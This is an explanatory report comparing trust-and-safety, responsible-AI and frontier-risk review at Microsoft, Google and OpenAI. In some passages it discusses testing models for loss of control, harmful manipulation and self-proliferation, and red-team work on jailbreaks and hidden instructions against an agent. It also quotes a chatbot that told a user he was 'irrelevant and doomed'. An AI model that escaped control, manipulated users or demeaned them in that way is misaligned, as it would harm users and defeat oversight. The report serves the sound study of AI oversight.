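# How AI companies divide responsible-AI review, trust and safety, and frontier-risk governance

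## What reviews does an AI company run, and how do they differ?

Large AI developers check their own systems for harm through several internal processes. The oldest, trust and safety, involves writing rules for how a product may be used, detecting breaches and acting on them. Responsible-AI review assesses how a particular AI product or use may affect people, including their rights, safety and fair treatment. The newest, frontier-risk governance, consists of the policies, tests and decision-makers that deal with severe, large-scale dangers from a company's most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do some version of this work, but they name it differently and divide it differently among teams.

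One chatbot can fall under all three kinds of review. Before launch, a responsible-AI reviewer may ask whether it serves some groups of users worse than others, while a frontier-risk team tests whether the underlying model could help a novice make a pathogen. Once it is in use, trust-and-safety staff may suspend a customer who writes phishing emails with it. Companies took up these concerns years apart and through different professions, which explains much of why the processes can fit together badly.

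### Where the processes came from

In the early days of the web, site owners and individual administrators did their own moderating. Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated moderation team, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the Trust & Safety Professional Association. The phrase "trust and safety" owes much to the auction site eBay. In *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, Guarna (2026) used company documents to follow eBay from 1995 to 2007, as the phrase became the name of a department and then of a discipline. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it grew, wanted a centrally regulated marketplace. Guarna argues that talk of protecting users made central control acceptable to people who had liked Omidyar's idea. Other platforms then copied eBay's model.

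The first trust and safety teams dealt with fraud, spam, phishing and malware, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. Social media added hate speech, harassment and extremist content to their work. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes the work today as a combination of automated detection, human review and slow expert investigations. The field is also broader than outsiders tend to think. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former professionals for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* and stress that most people in the field are not content moderators. Since eBay, though, the usual focus has remained people's conduct on services that already exist.

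Responsible-AI review addresses a different risk, that a system may hurt people even when everyone uses it as intended. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed seven objectives and four areas of work the company would avoid, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google DeepMind's *UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described a central team that reviews the ethics of new AI before launch, with help from specialists in fairness, privacy and human rights.

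Microsoft wrote its version down in more detail. In June 2022 it released the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard* (Microsoft, 2022), a list of requirements for product teams. With it came a template for the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment* (Microsoft, 2022), the form in which a team records what a system may do to people, organisations and society. Microsoft said that the law had not caught up with AI's risks and that its engineers needed something more concrete than principles. One concern at the time was systems that claim to infer people's emotional states. Microsoft announced in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) that it had decided to analyse every such system carefully.

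Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a review in which the decision depended on how the technology would be used. A law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition to check drivers at traffic stops, speed up prison check-in, and verify prisoners as they moved around inside. An employee reported the request, and it went to a working group on "Sensitive Uses", Microsoft's term for uses that need extra scrutiny. The group refused to support the use at traffic stops because the technology was too immature given the harm a false match could cause. It allowed a proof of concept inside the prison, provided that humans stayed in control and staff were trained.

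Frontier-risk governance shifted the focus to the model itself. OpenAI (2023) published its first *Preparedness Framework* as a beta that December, saying that research on catastrophic AI risk had fallen far short of what was needed. OpenAI graded each model's risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It would release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring use or restricting access. OpenAI described the framework as just one piece of its approach and said it handled other issues, including bias, hallucination and misuse, elsewhere.

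Microsoft's *UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says that Microsoft and OpenAI had been jointly reviewing frontier models before release since 2021. Published policies followed in 2023. By the spring of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a detailed one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Such a policy is generally called a frontier safety framework.

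Governments then made the format standard. On 21 May 2024 sixteen companies, among them all four discussed here, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
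- explain in advance what it would do if a model reached one, up to not developing or deploying the model at all
- assign roles and resources for all this, and publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France

In February 2025, the UK government recorded on its page for the commitments that more organisations had joined. A later edition of METR's comparison covers twelve published policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommends much the same components in its *Issue Brief* on these frameworks: clear thresholds, a rationale for them, and a plan for testing whether a model has crossed one.

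The Seoul commitments do not require a company to explain how its new framework connects with its existing trust-and-safety and responsible-AI work. A signatory could meet every commitment by adding a separate process alongside the old ones.

### The reviews side by side

The comparison below uses the fullest public texts on responsible-AI review and frontier risk, which are Microsoft's rules and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, respectively. The trust-and-safety column describes the field in general. Other companies differ in the details. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or further review. A usage policy sets the rules for what customers may do with a model or product.

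| | Trust and safety | Responsible-AI review (Microsoft) | Frontier-risk governance (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff examine | User conduct: content, accounts, transactions | A product or proposed use, and its effects on people | A model's dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards for a planned deployment |
| What triggers a review | A user's report, an automated flag or an investigator's lead | Any AI system; after that, a new intended use, a new release stage or the passing of a year | A new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, where no existing report on safeguards covers the risk |
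| How severe the harm must be | No fixed minimum; spam is enough | No minimum for the basic assessment. A Sensitive Uses review needs, for instance, a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm to one person | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| What counts as evidence | The content or activity itself, read against the usage policy | A written Impact Assessment, test results against release criteria, past cases | Capability tests, expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
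| When it happens | Mostly after launch, continuously | Before development starts, then before each new release stage | Before deployment, and also during development for the most dangerous models |
| Who decides | Trust-and-safety staff and their automated systems, under company policy | Reviewers whom the business unit designates; senior leadership for novel, high-impact cases | A Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leadership decides, a board committee oversees |

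The reviews differ most in the severity row. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas psychological harm to one person can be enough for Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst dangers get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is reasonable for a specialised process, but a product that gravely injured two hundred people would fall far below the frontier bar, and someone else in the company would have to catch it.

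Nearly everything in the table comes from what companies have published about how they intend to work, which doesn't show whether staff follow those processes when a launch date is close. Companies rarely publish organisation charts, so outsiders usually can't tell who reports to whom, how many people do each job, or whether the reviewers in one process read the findings of another. The Seoul commitments let signatories withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. OpenAI says that it documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally and that employees may ask for a summary, but it reserves the right to redact what it publishes. The facial-recognition case is closer to evidence of actual practice, but Microsoft chose the case and described it without giving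 the customer's name or the date.

There is little independent evidence about daily practice. Shulruff and Menking interviewed people between June 2023 and July 2024 about their careers across the technology industry, without focusing on AI launches. Trust-and-safety professionals described having responsibility but limited autonomy, which is relevant to the bottom row of the table. A team may be formally responsible for a problem but unable to delay the product that causes it.

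The documents also go out of date quickly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices line up with new laws, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation. By August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, after its models began to approach or cross the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to outside customers. The 2025 framework set fewer checkpoints for most models. To determine which rule applied to a given launch, an outsider first has to establish which document was in force.

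### How a hazard gets past all of them

Some hazards are on no review process's list. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". Under its 2025 rules, a danger must pass five tests before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the tools of about 2021 could not have produced it at that scale or cost, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each test is sensible, but together they exclude slow harms that can be remedied, familiar harms that AI only makes more common, and dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI has a second list for capabilities that need more research, but it too is limited to those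 that could contribute to severe harm.

The other processes can also miss harms. Microsoft's Impact Assessment is organised around a system's intended uses, so much depends on whether the team filling in the form can imagine unintended ones. Trust-and-safety staff who look for violations of a usage policy may find none when a product harms a user who is following the rules.

A hazard can also go unaddressed when every team knows about it but none is responsible for it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework's tracked categories in 2025, it explicitly left the problem to its rules for model behaviour, its usage policy and its misuse investigations. The framework doesn't specify whether the teams taking over got the staff, the tests and the authority to stop a launch. The same difficulty arises wherever a company reviews the model first and the product later, as Microsoft described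 doing in 2023. Model reviewers can assume that the product team will add filters, while the product team assumes that a model which passed review is safe to build on. Dividing the work by type of system has a similar weakness, because a frontier model becomes an existing product when it ships. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that OpenAI had one team for existing products such as ChatGPT and another for frontier models.

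Severity thresholds can also miss harms that are small for each person but large in total. Trust-and-safety staff typically judge one message or one account at a time. If a chatbot left each of ten million users very slightly worse off, no single conversation would look bad enough to act on, and the total harm would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. Responsible-AI review is better suited to this problem, because it covers effects on society and its basic assessment has no minimum severity. But it happens mostly before release, when there is no evidence yet of a small effect on millions of people.

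The last route is change after approval, which companies write rules to cover. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to the conditions in which a model runs, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or adding "significant new features". The rule applies only if the change makes the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable, so someone must first judge whether a new review is needed.

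Microsoft's Standard has a gap at the same point. Teams must update the Impact Assessment every year, when they add new intended uses, and before a new release stage. They must update customer documentation on more occasions, including any change in functionality. Read literally, the Standard would allow a team to give a product a new ability, describe it correctly to customers, and leave the assessment of its effects on people unchanged until the next annual update. Microsoft's practice may well be stricter. It said in 2023 that it updated its measurements for Bing Chat, its search chatbot at the time, whenever the product changed.

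### An invented case: adding memory to an approved model

A hypothetical company has adopted Microsoft's Standard and OpenAI's 2025 framework word for word. In March it releases a general-purpose assistant that has passed every review. In September it adds memory, so the assistant now keeps facts about each user and brings them up in later conversations. The engineers have added a store of notes and some code that feeds the relevant ones to the model, but they have not changed the model itself.

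The frontier-risk process would probably not start again. Memory might count as a significant new feature, but the framework's test is whether it makes the March reports inapplicable, and remembering a user's birthday doesn't add to the model's knowledge of pathogens. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases if someone refers them to it. The process should start again if the assistant can also act on its own for days at a time, because memory could then let it complete a long cyber operation that it would previously have lost track of, and the March tests would understate what it can do. Even then, the new tests would cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, but not how a lonely person is affected by an assistant that remembers everything they have told it.

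In responsible-AI review, the outcome depends on how the product team fills in a form. If the team records "personal companion" as a new intended use, it must update the Impact Assessment. If it describes the product as still a general assistant, with better memory of its users, the next compulsory update comes in March, unless the feature goes through a preview stage first. The Sensitive Uses route is more promising, because Microsoft's definition covers a significant risk of emotional or psychological harm, almost any scenario that involves children or other vulnerable people, and significant restrictions of privacy, which matter if two people share an account. But that route depends on a thoughtful employee who knows the definition, sees the memory store as more than a convenience, and reports the feature.

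Trust and safety would most likely be the last team to encounter the feature, after launch, through how people used it. A man who has the assistant keep a record of his former wife's movements is violating any ordinary usage policy, and the stored notes might help investigators prove it. But someone who talks to the assistant for six hours every night because it remembers what their friends forget is breaking no rule, so an automated filter that checks each message for prohibited content would flag nothing. The team might hear of the case only if a relative complained.

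## How does Microsoft connect responsible-AI review with frontier-risk review?

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, the central team that takes the company's hardest responsible-AI cases, is responsible for noticing a feature like the invented assistant's memory. Microsoft looks for catastrophic dangers in its most capable models under a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as integrated with its wider AI governance. The published rules largely support that description for models that Microsoft builds itself. They connect the reviews much less when a Microsoft product runs on a model from OpenAI, and the joint body that the two companies set up to review such models has a disputed record.

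### The Office of Responsible AI and its cases

The Responsible AI Council is the program's most senior body. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead it, and corporate vice presidents from every part of the business sit on it. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the Council holds quarterly oversight meetings. Division leaders put policy into practice, and "champions" inside the product groups help engineers follow it. A champion knows the product better than a central reviewer could, but works alongside the people who want to ship it, so the program depends heavily on which cases reach the Office.

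Microsoft reviews generative-AI products before release. An employee answers a few factual questions, and an automated system uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 of these cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. At that volume, an expert may never closely examine a product that was put in the wrong category. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes.

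The Office looks more closely at Sensitive Uses. A system qualifies if someone could foresee a use, or a misuse, that would do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system for prioritising access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a workplace safety alarm might if it failed
- restrict or undermine a person's human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might if it limited the right to assemble

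Including misuse partly offsets the Impact Assessment's focus on intended uses. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international disclosure scheme, Microsoft says teams must report these sensitive uses to the Office, while the Office sets specific limits on a separate category of "restricted" uses.

The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Microsoft says that over 30% of that year's cases involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or similar autonomy, and that nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Microsoft doesn't report how many proposals the team refused, changed or approved as submitted, so these figures show the team's workload but not how its reviews affected the proposals.

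One of the cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. These don't obviously meet any of the three criteria, so the team seems to apply the criteria generously. The team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and identified risks such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no figure or baseline.

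In 2025 the Office added an Emerging Technologies program, in which staff study new capabilities before formal policy covers them and advise the teams building them. Microsoft's examples are memory and agents that operate a computer as a person would. It calls these "frontier" capabilities, mainly in the sense that they are new. Memory, for example, is not one of the dangers that Microsoft rates under its Frontier Governance Framework. The program is a sensible way to address hazards that neither formal policy nor the framework covers, provided that the Office hears about a feature while engineers can still change it.

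### A model's route through the frontier framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, lists five dangerous capabilities that staff watch for. Three are helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, helping with destructive cyberattacks, and doing expert work autonomously, including AI research. The revision added loss of control, where people could no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and harmful manipulation, the ability to distort people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

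Microsoft's current framework applies to models covered by the frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. It also applies to any model that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The earlier *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) left more to Microsoft's judgement. It applied if staff were aiming for or expected frontier capabilities, or if the initial training had used more than 10^26 computing operations.

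The new model first takes what Microsoft calls a leading-indicator assessment. Staff run benchmarks for general abilities that they regard as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every model passes gives no warning. It runs the tests during and after the main stage of training, after later tuning, before deployment, and then at least every six months. Starting this early lets Microsoft pause before it has a finished product to defend. However, the tests measure general ability, which is only a proxy for danger, and Microsoft says it intends to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly.

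A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined these as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the general abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The 2026 version drops the definition, so whoever reads the results has to rely more on their own judgement.

In the deeper assessment, staff try to draw out the most dangerous performance that a plausible attacker could get. They may fine-tune the model, give it tools or set several copies to work together. They also consider how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside testers. Staff then rate the model on each capability, before counting any safeguards. In simplified form, the scales are:

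| Rating | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Gathers public information but can't meaningfully plan or execute an attack | Does a few basic tasks that would take a person under an hour | Deployment under ordinary responsible-AI requirements |
| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Automates parts of low-level phishing or spoofing for an unskilled attacker | Does tasks worth a few hours of human work, with help when complex errors arise | Deployment under ordinary responsible-AI requirements |
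| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a science or engineering education with a known one | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill to cause severe disruption | Does several days' worth of general work, or most coding at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost | Further review and safeguards |

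The last column shows the main link between the two processes. A low or medium rating ends the special treatment and returns the model to Microsoft's ordinary responsible-AI program. A model with such a rating can still do harm. For example, one that helps an unskilled criminal with parts of a phishing campaign rates only medium, so other reviewers have to deal with the phishing. Microsoft does specify which program handles dangers below the frontier threshold, which the Seoul commitments don't require.

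When a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft tightens security around it. For a high rating, that security must hold against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. Microsoft also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors for abuse and may release it first to a small group of trusted users. Staff then rate the model again with the safeguards in place, and the result must be low or medium. If they can't lower it that far, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment. The second rating assumes the safeguards work, so if a user finds a way around the refusals, the original rating is the better guide to what the model will do.

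The file then goes to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates, with a recommendation based on the claims that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. In the framework, Microsoft doesn't name these officers or mention the Responsible AI Council, so it isn't clear whether the people who oversee responsible-AI policy also decide frontier cases. The Chief Responsible AI Officer does review any change to the framework before Microsoft adopts it.

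Product teams and outside developers are also supposed to receive a summary of the test results and a note of the remaining risks along with the model. Microsoft gives bias and discrimination as examples of these risks because they depend heavily on where and how someone uses the model. Sharing this information should make it harder for model reviewers or product teams to wrongly assume the other has handled a risk. Microsoft offers no evidence on whether product teams act on the notes.

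### The Standard after its 2026 rebuild

Microsoft has rebuilt its 2022 Responsible AI Standard and presented the new version in its 2026 report. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild it. The new Standard divides AI technology into models, platform services (tools developers use to build and run their own systems) and applications. Core requirements apply to all three, and additional scenario requirements apply in particular circumstances, such as when a team works on a frontier model, an agent or a product that people may confide in.

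The first core requirement for each kind of technology is to "know" it, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. In a post announcing the report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft said that systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, for example, get some of its strictest measures.

Microsoft's rules on emotional and social interactions form its Sensitive Interactions Policy, one of several measures it took as concern grew about harm from companion-like chatbots. The policy covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions. Product teams must use techniques that prevent a system from behaving as if it were human, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. The policy would cover the assistant from the invented case because of its memory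 feature, no matter how its team described the product. Microsoft hasn't explained how a reviewer decides that a boundary works, or how much attachment is too much.

The frontier framework reaches engineers by the same route. Microsoft says that a team following the core and scenario requirements for models will "arrive at the same expectations" as the framework sets. That could be the most useful integration in the program, since an engineer under deadline pressure is more likely to follow one set of instructions than to reconcile two policies. But Microsoft's account describes how the new Standard is organised without reproducing the requirements, so an outsider who relies on it can't confirm that the expectations match or that Microsoft has closed the old Standard's gap on new functions.

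### What Microsoft checked in its own models

The fullest account of an actual review concerns MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, two Microsoft models that generate images from text. The development teams focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They first filtered the training data to make the models less likely to learn to produce such images in detail.

The team then tested MAI-Image-1 without external safeguards, and it produced some harmful pictures in response to hostile prompts. Adding filters on both prompts and images improved the results. A set of internal adversarial prompts exposed cases that the filters had missed, so the team added more detectors before trying a public benchmark. A final check on child safety found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the prompt didn't mention them. The team made the filter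 more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures too.

For MAI-Image-2, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. Microsoft says they found very few that might be harmful, all of them ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised content involving children, and the team judged the model's risk to be low. Microsoft did further checks before offering the model to developers on Foundry, its AI platform. It did more when it added the models to Bing Image Creator, where automated judges examine the finished pictures. Microsoft uses findings from the platform to inform the safeguards for applications, and vice versa.

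This is decent evidence that Microsoft tests a model and then tests it again in its products. It is weaker evidence about how safe the models are, because apart from those 2,000 images the case study has almost no numbers. Microsoft describes the failures as "limited", "mild" and "very small" without giving rates. The case study doesn't include deepfakes of real people among the main risks, although Microsoft warns about deepfakes elsewhere in the same report. It also doesn't cover whether the models depict different groups fairly, a classic responsible-AI question. Microsoft has a benchmark for fair representation, so its staff may well have checked this and left it out of the case study.

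MAI-Thinking-1 would be a better test of the link with frontier review. It is a general-purpose reasoning model, and its developers identified harmful content, cyber misuse and risks from agents as the things to examine. The company gave selected customers a private preview and opened a public preview in August 2026. Microsoft's case study gives no test results for the model, no ratings for weapons, cyber or autonomy, and no statement on whether the frontier framework applied to it. The framework commits Microsoft to publishing a model's risk classification, which it could do in the model's own documentation. But the case study shows little about how a model passes from frontier assessment into responsible-AI review.

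### Where the integration stops

The best evidence that Microsoft connects the two reviews is that they share staff and processes. The AI Red Team, which ran more than 100 operations in 2025, tests ordinary products and develops methods for finding hidden backdoors in models. Outside reports go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates both security flaws and harmful AI behaviour. In 2025 it received over 11,000 submissions and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600. Microsoft lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the most frequent subjects, so a team that handles everyday product failures also receives reports about risks covered by the frontier framework. It has incident playbooks for 13 topics that bring together security, product and legal staff.

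The frontier framework is still a separate policy, as Microsoft says, so someone has to keep it consistent with the company's other documents. The framework and the transparency report already differ on what changed in February 2026. Microsoft says in the transparency report that the revisions "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", but the framework's change log lists a new scope and a new schedule for repeating the deeper assessment. Microsoft used to promise to repeat that assessment at least every six months. It now promises to do so when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers gain the ability to fine-tune it. Practice may have changed before the text did. Either way, someone now has to decide whether a change is material, although the simpler leading-indicator tests are still repeated every six months.

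The gap is bigger for loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft added both after new legal requirements appeared in Europe and the United States, but in February 2026 it had no rating thresholds for either. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them before deployment and how much risk to accept. Without thresholds, staff can't give a model the low or medium rating that would return it to ordinary review, or the high rating that would hold it back. Microsoft also prohibits customers from using its generative-AI services for harmful manipulation, which helps against customers who set out to deceive but does little about products that manipulate users without any customer intending it. The Sensitive Interactions Policy may catch some of those products, but it concerns emotional entanglement and wasn't written to measure what a model can do at scale.

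Microsoft's frontier framework covers models that Microsoft develops and those it has fine-tuned very heavily. When the amount of computation used to train an outside model is unknown, the threshold for heavy fine-tuning is a third of 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary customisation takes. Microsoft can therefore put an unmodified or lightly adapted OpenAI model into a product without rating the model under the framework. The product still goes through responsible-AI review, and Microsoft's central teams may test the model as part of that review. For catastrophic risk, though, Microsoft relies on OpenAI's rules and on OpenAI to apply them.

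This exception is large and likely to last. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and Microsoft (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI in February that the terms had not changed. The exception also matters more now because OpenAI's models have begun to approach or cross OpenAI's own danger thresholds.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

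In its submission for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger review by a joint Deployment Safety Board, either before a model's first release or before a later deployment. Teams prepared detailed files for the board, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building models. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product. It said the process had covered several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. As described, this process connected responsible-AI review with frontier review more closely than anything in Microsoft's current framework does for outside models.

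Former OpenAI staff say that in 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Fortune (2023) reported a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, in which a user said a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". The magazine couldn't confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. That doesn't rule out a newer model having replaced the earlier ones by the time of the complaint.

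The allegation about approval became public in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft went ahead with the tests without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the allegation, saying the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

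Later accounts supported Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports the same unapproved test and adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell the board about it. It also describes a separate episode in which Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

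In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to an Indian outlet's summary of it, Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing in India against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft confirmed it had run the test after the investigation appeared.

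If that report is right, Shaw's 2024 denial was wrong on the central fact. But the report is secondhand and includes neither the wording nor the date of Microsoft's statement. As relayed, the statement confirms which model Microsoft used but not whether anyone had approved the test. The named witnesses on approval all come from OpenAI, and the published accounts may well share sources, so they shouldn't count as several independent confirmations. Most likely, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Shaw could still be right that a review preceded the launch in early 2023.

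A smaller failure in April 2024 is easier to establish because the team responsible admitted it. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia withdrew an AI model within hours of publishing it and said they had "accidentally missed" a required safety test, according to a report that Slashdot excerpted. An employee told the reporter that Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and that the board tested for problems such as violent or disturbing content. That sounds like a company-wide checkpoint for Microsoft's own models, with a much broader remit than the joint board of 2023. Either the original board's remit had expanded or Microsoft had given another body the same name.

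The board's current status is unclear. Microsoft gives it no role in the February 2026 framework, which leaves decisions to executive officers, or in the governance chapter of the 2026 transparency report. The companies may have closed or renamed the board, or it may still review OpenAI's models under an arrangement that neither document covers.

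## How does Google divide review between DeepMind and its products?

Google uses its own Gemini models in its products, so for those products it doesn't depend on another company's tests for catastrophic risk, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, approves models for release, while separate reviewers and forums within Google examine the applications that use them. Google publishes a fair amount about both kinds of review but very little about how findings from one reach the other.

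### Two routes to release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the clearest public description of this division. DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Google reviews applications, which are far more numerous, through internal launch systems, a central group of risk experts, and forums for particular kinds of application. Google doesn't specify which of these reviewers can stop a product. Laurie Richardson, who runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, announced the report together in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026), so the two sides at least report to the public jointly.

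Model and application reviews both start from one internal list of AI risks. Google (2025) said in its entry for the OECD's disclosure scheme that it tests models for only some of these risks, such as offensive cyber skills, persuasion, child-safety harms and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Application tests cover many safety, privacy and security problems and check whether the product follows the policies that apply to it. After launch, staff also check whether a known problem in one application has appeared in another.

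Google reviews a model separately from what somebody builds with it. DeepMind tests models for both ordinary and catastrophic harms. Child safety, for example, is on the list for models.

The second route is necessary because some safeguards exist only in the product, so no test of Gemini alone could establish whether they work. When Gemini carries out tasks in Chrome, for example, a separate AI model vetoes proposed actions that don't match what the user asked for. The user must also confirm payments, social-media posts and any use of saved credentials.

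Google also has a rough counterpart to the invented assistant's new memory. Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on data a user has chosen to connect, and Google assigned a Novel AI Testing team to evaluate it. Assigning a team is encouraging, but Google gives no results from the tests. The controls it describes, such as automatic deletion and conversations without personalisation, address privacy and would do little to help someone who had become too attached to the assistant.

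### Who decides and who advises

Google also has at least three councils. Based on public descriptions, none of them approves launches. Two deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

| Body | Who leads or belongs to it | Remit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Members not named | Model releases | Decides |
| Application reviews and forums | Central risk experts and product forums | Product launches | Review launches; Google doesn't say who has the final word |
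| Responsibility and Safety Council | Helen King and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer | DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations, judged against Google's AI Principles | Evaluates and advises |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Extreme risks from future AGI systems | Recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Advises management and the board |

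Google DeepMind describes the remits of its two councils on an overview page, *Responsibility & Safety*, and in a blog post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025). According to the blog post, the AGI Safety Council analyses risks and makes recommendations. The Responsibility and Safety Council may have more influence than the word "advises" suggests, since a product team would find it awkward to ignore a verdict that its project breaches the AI Principles. But neither source describes that council as having a veto.

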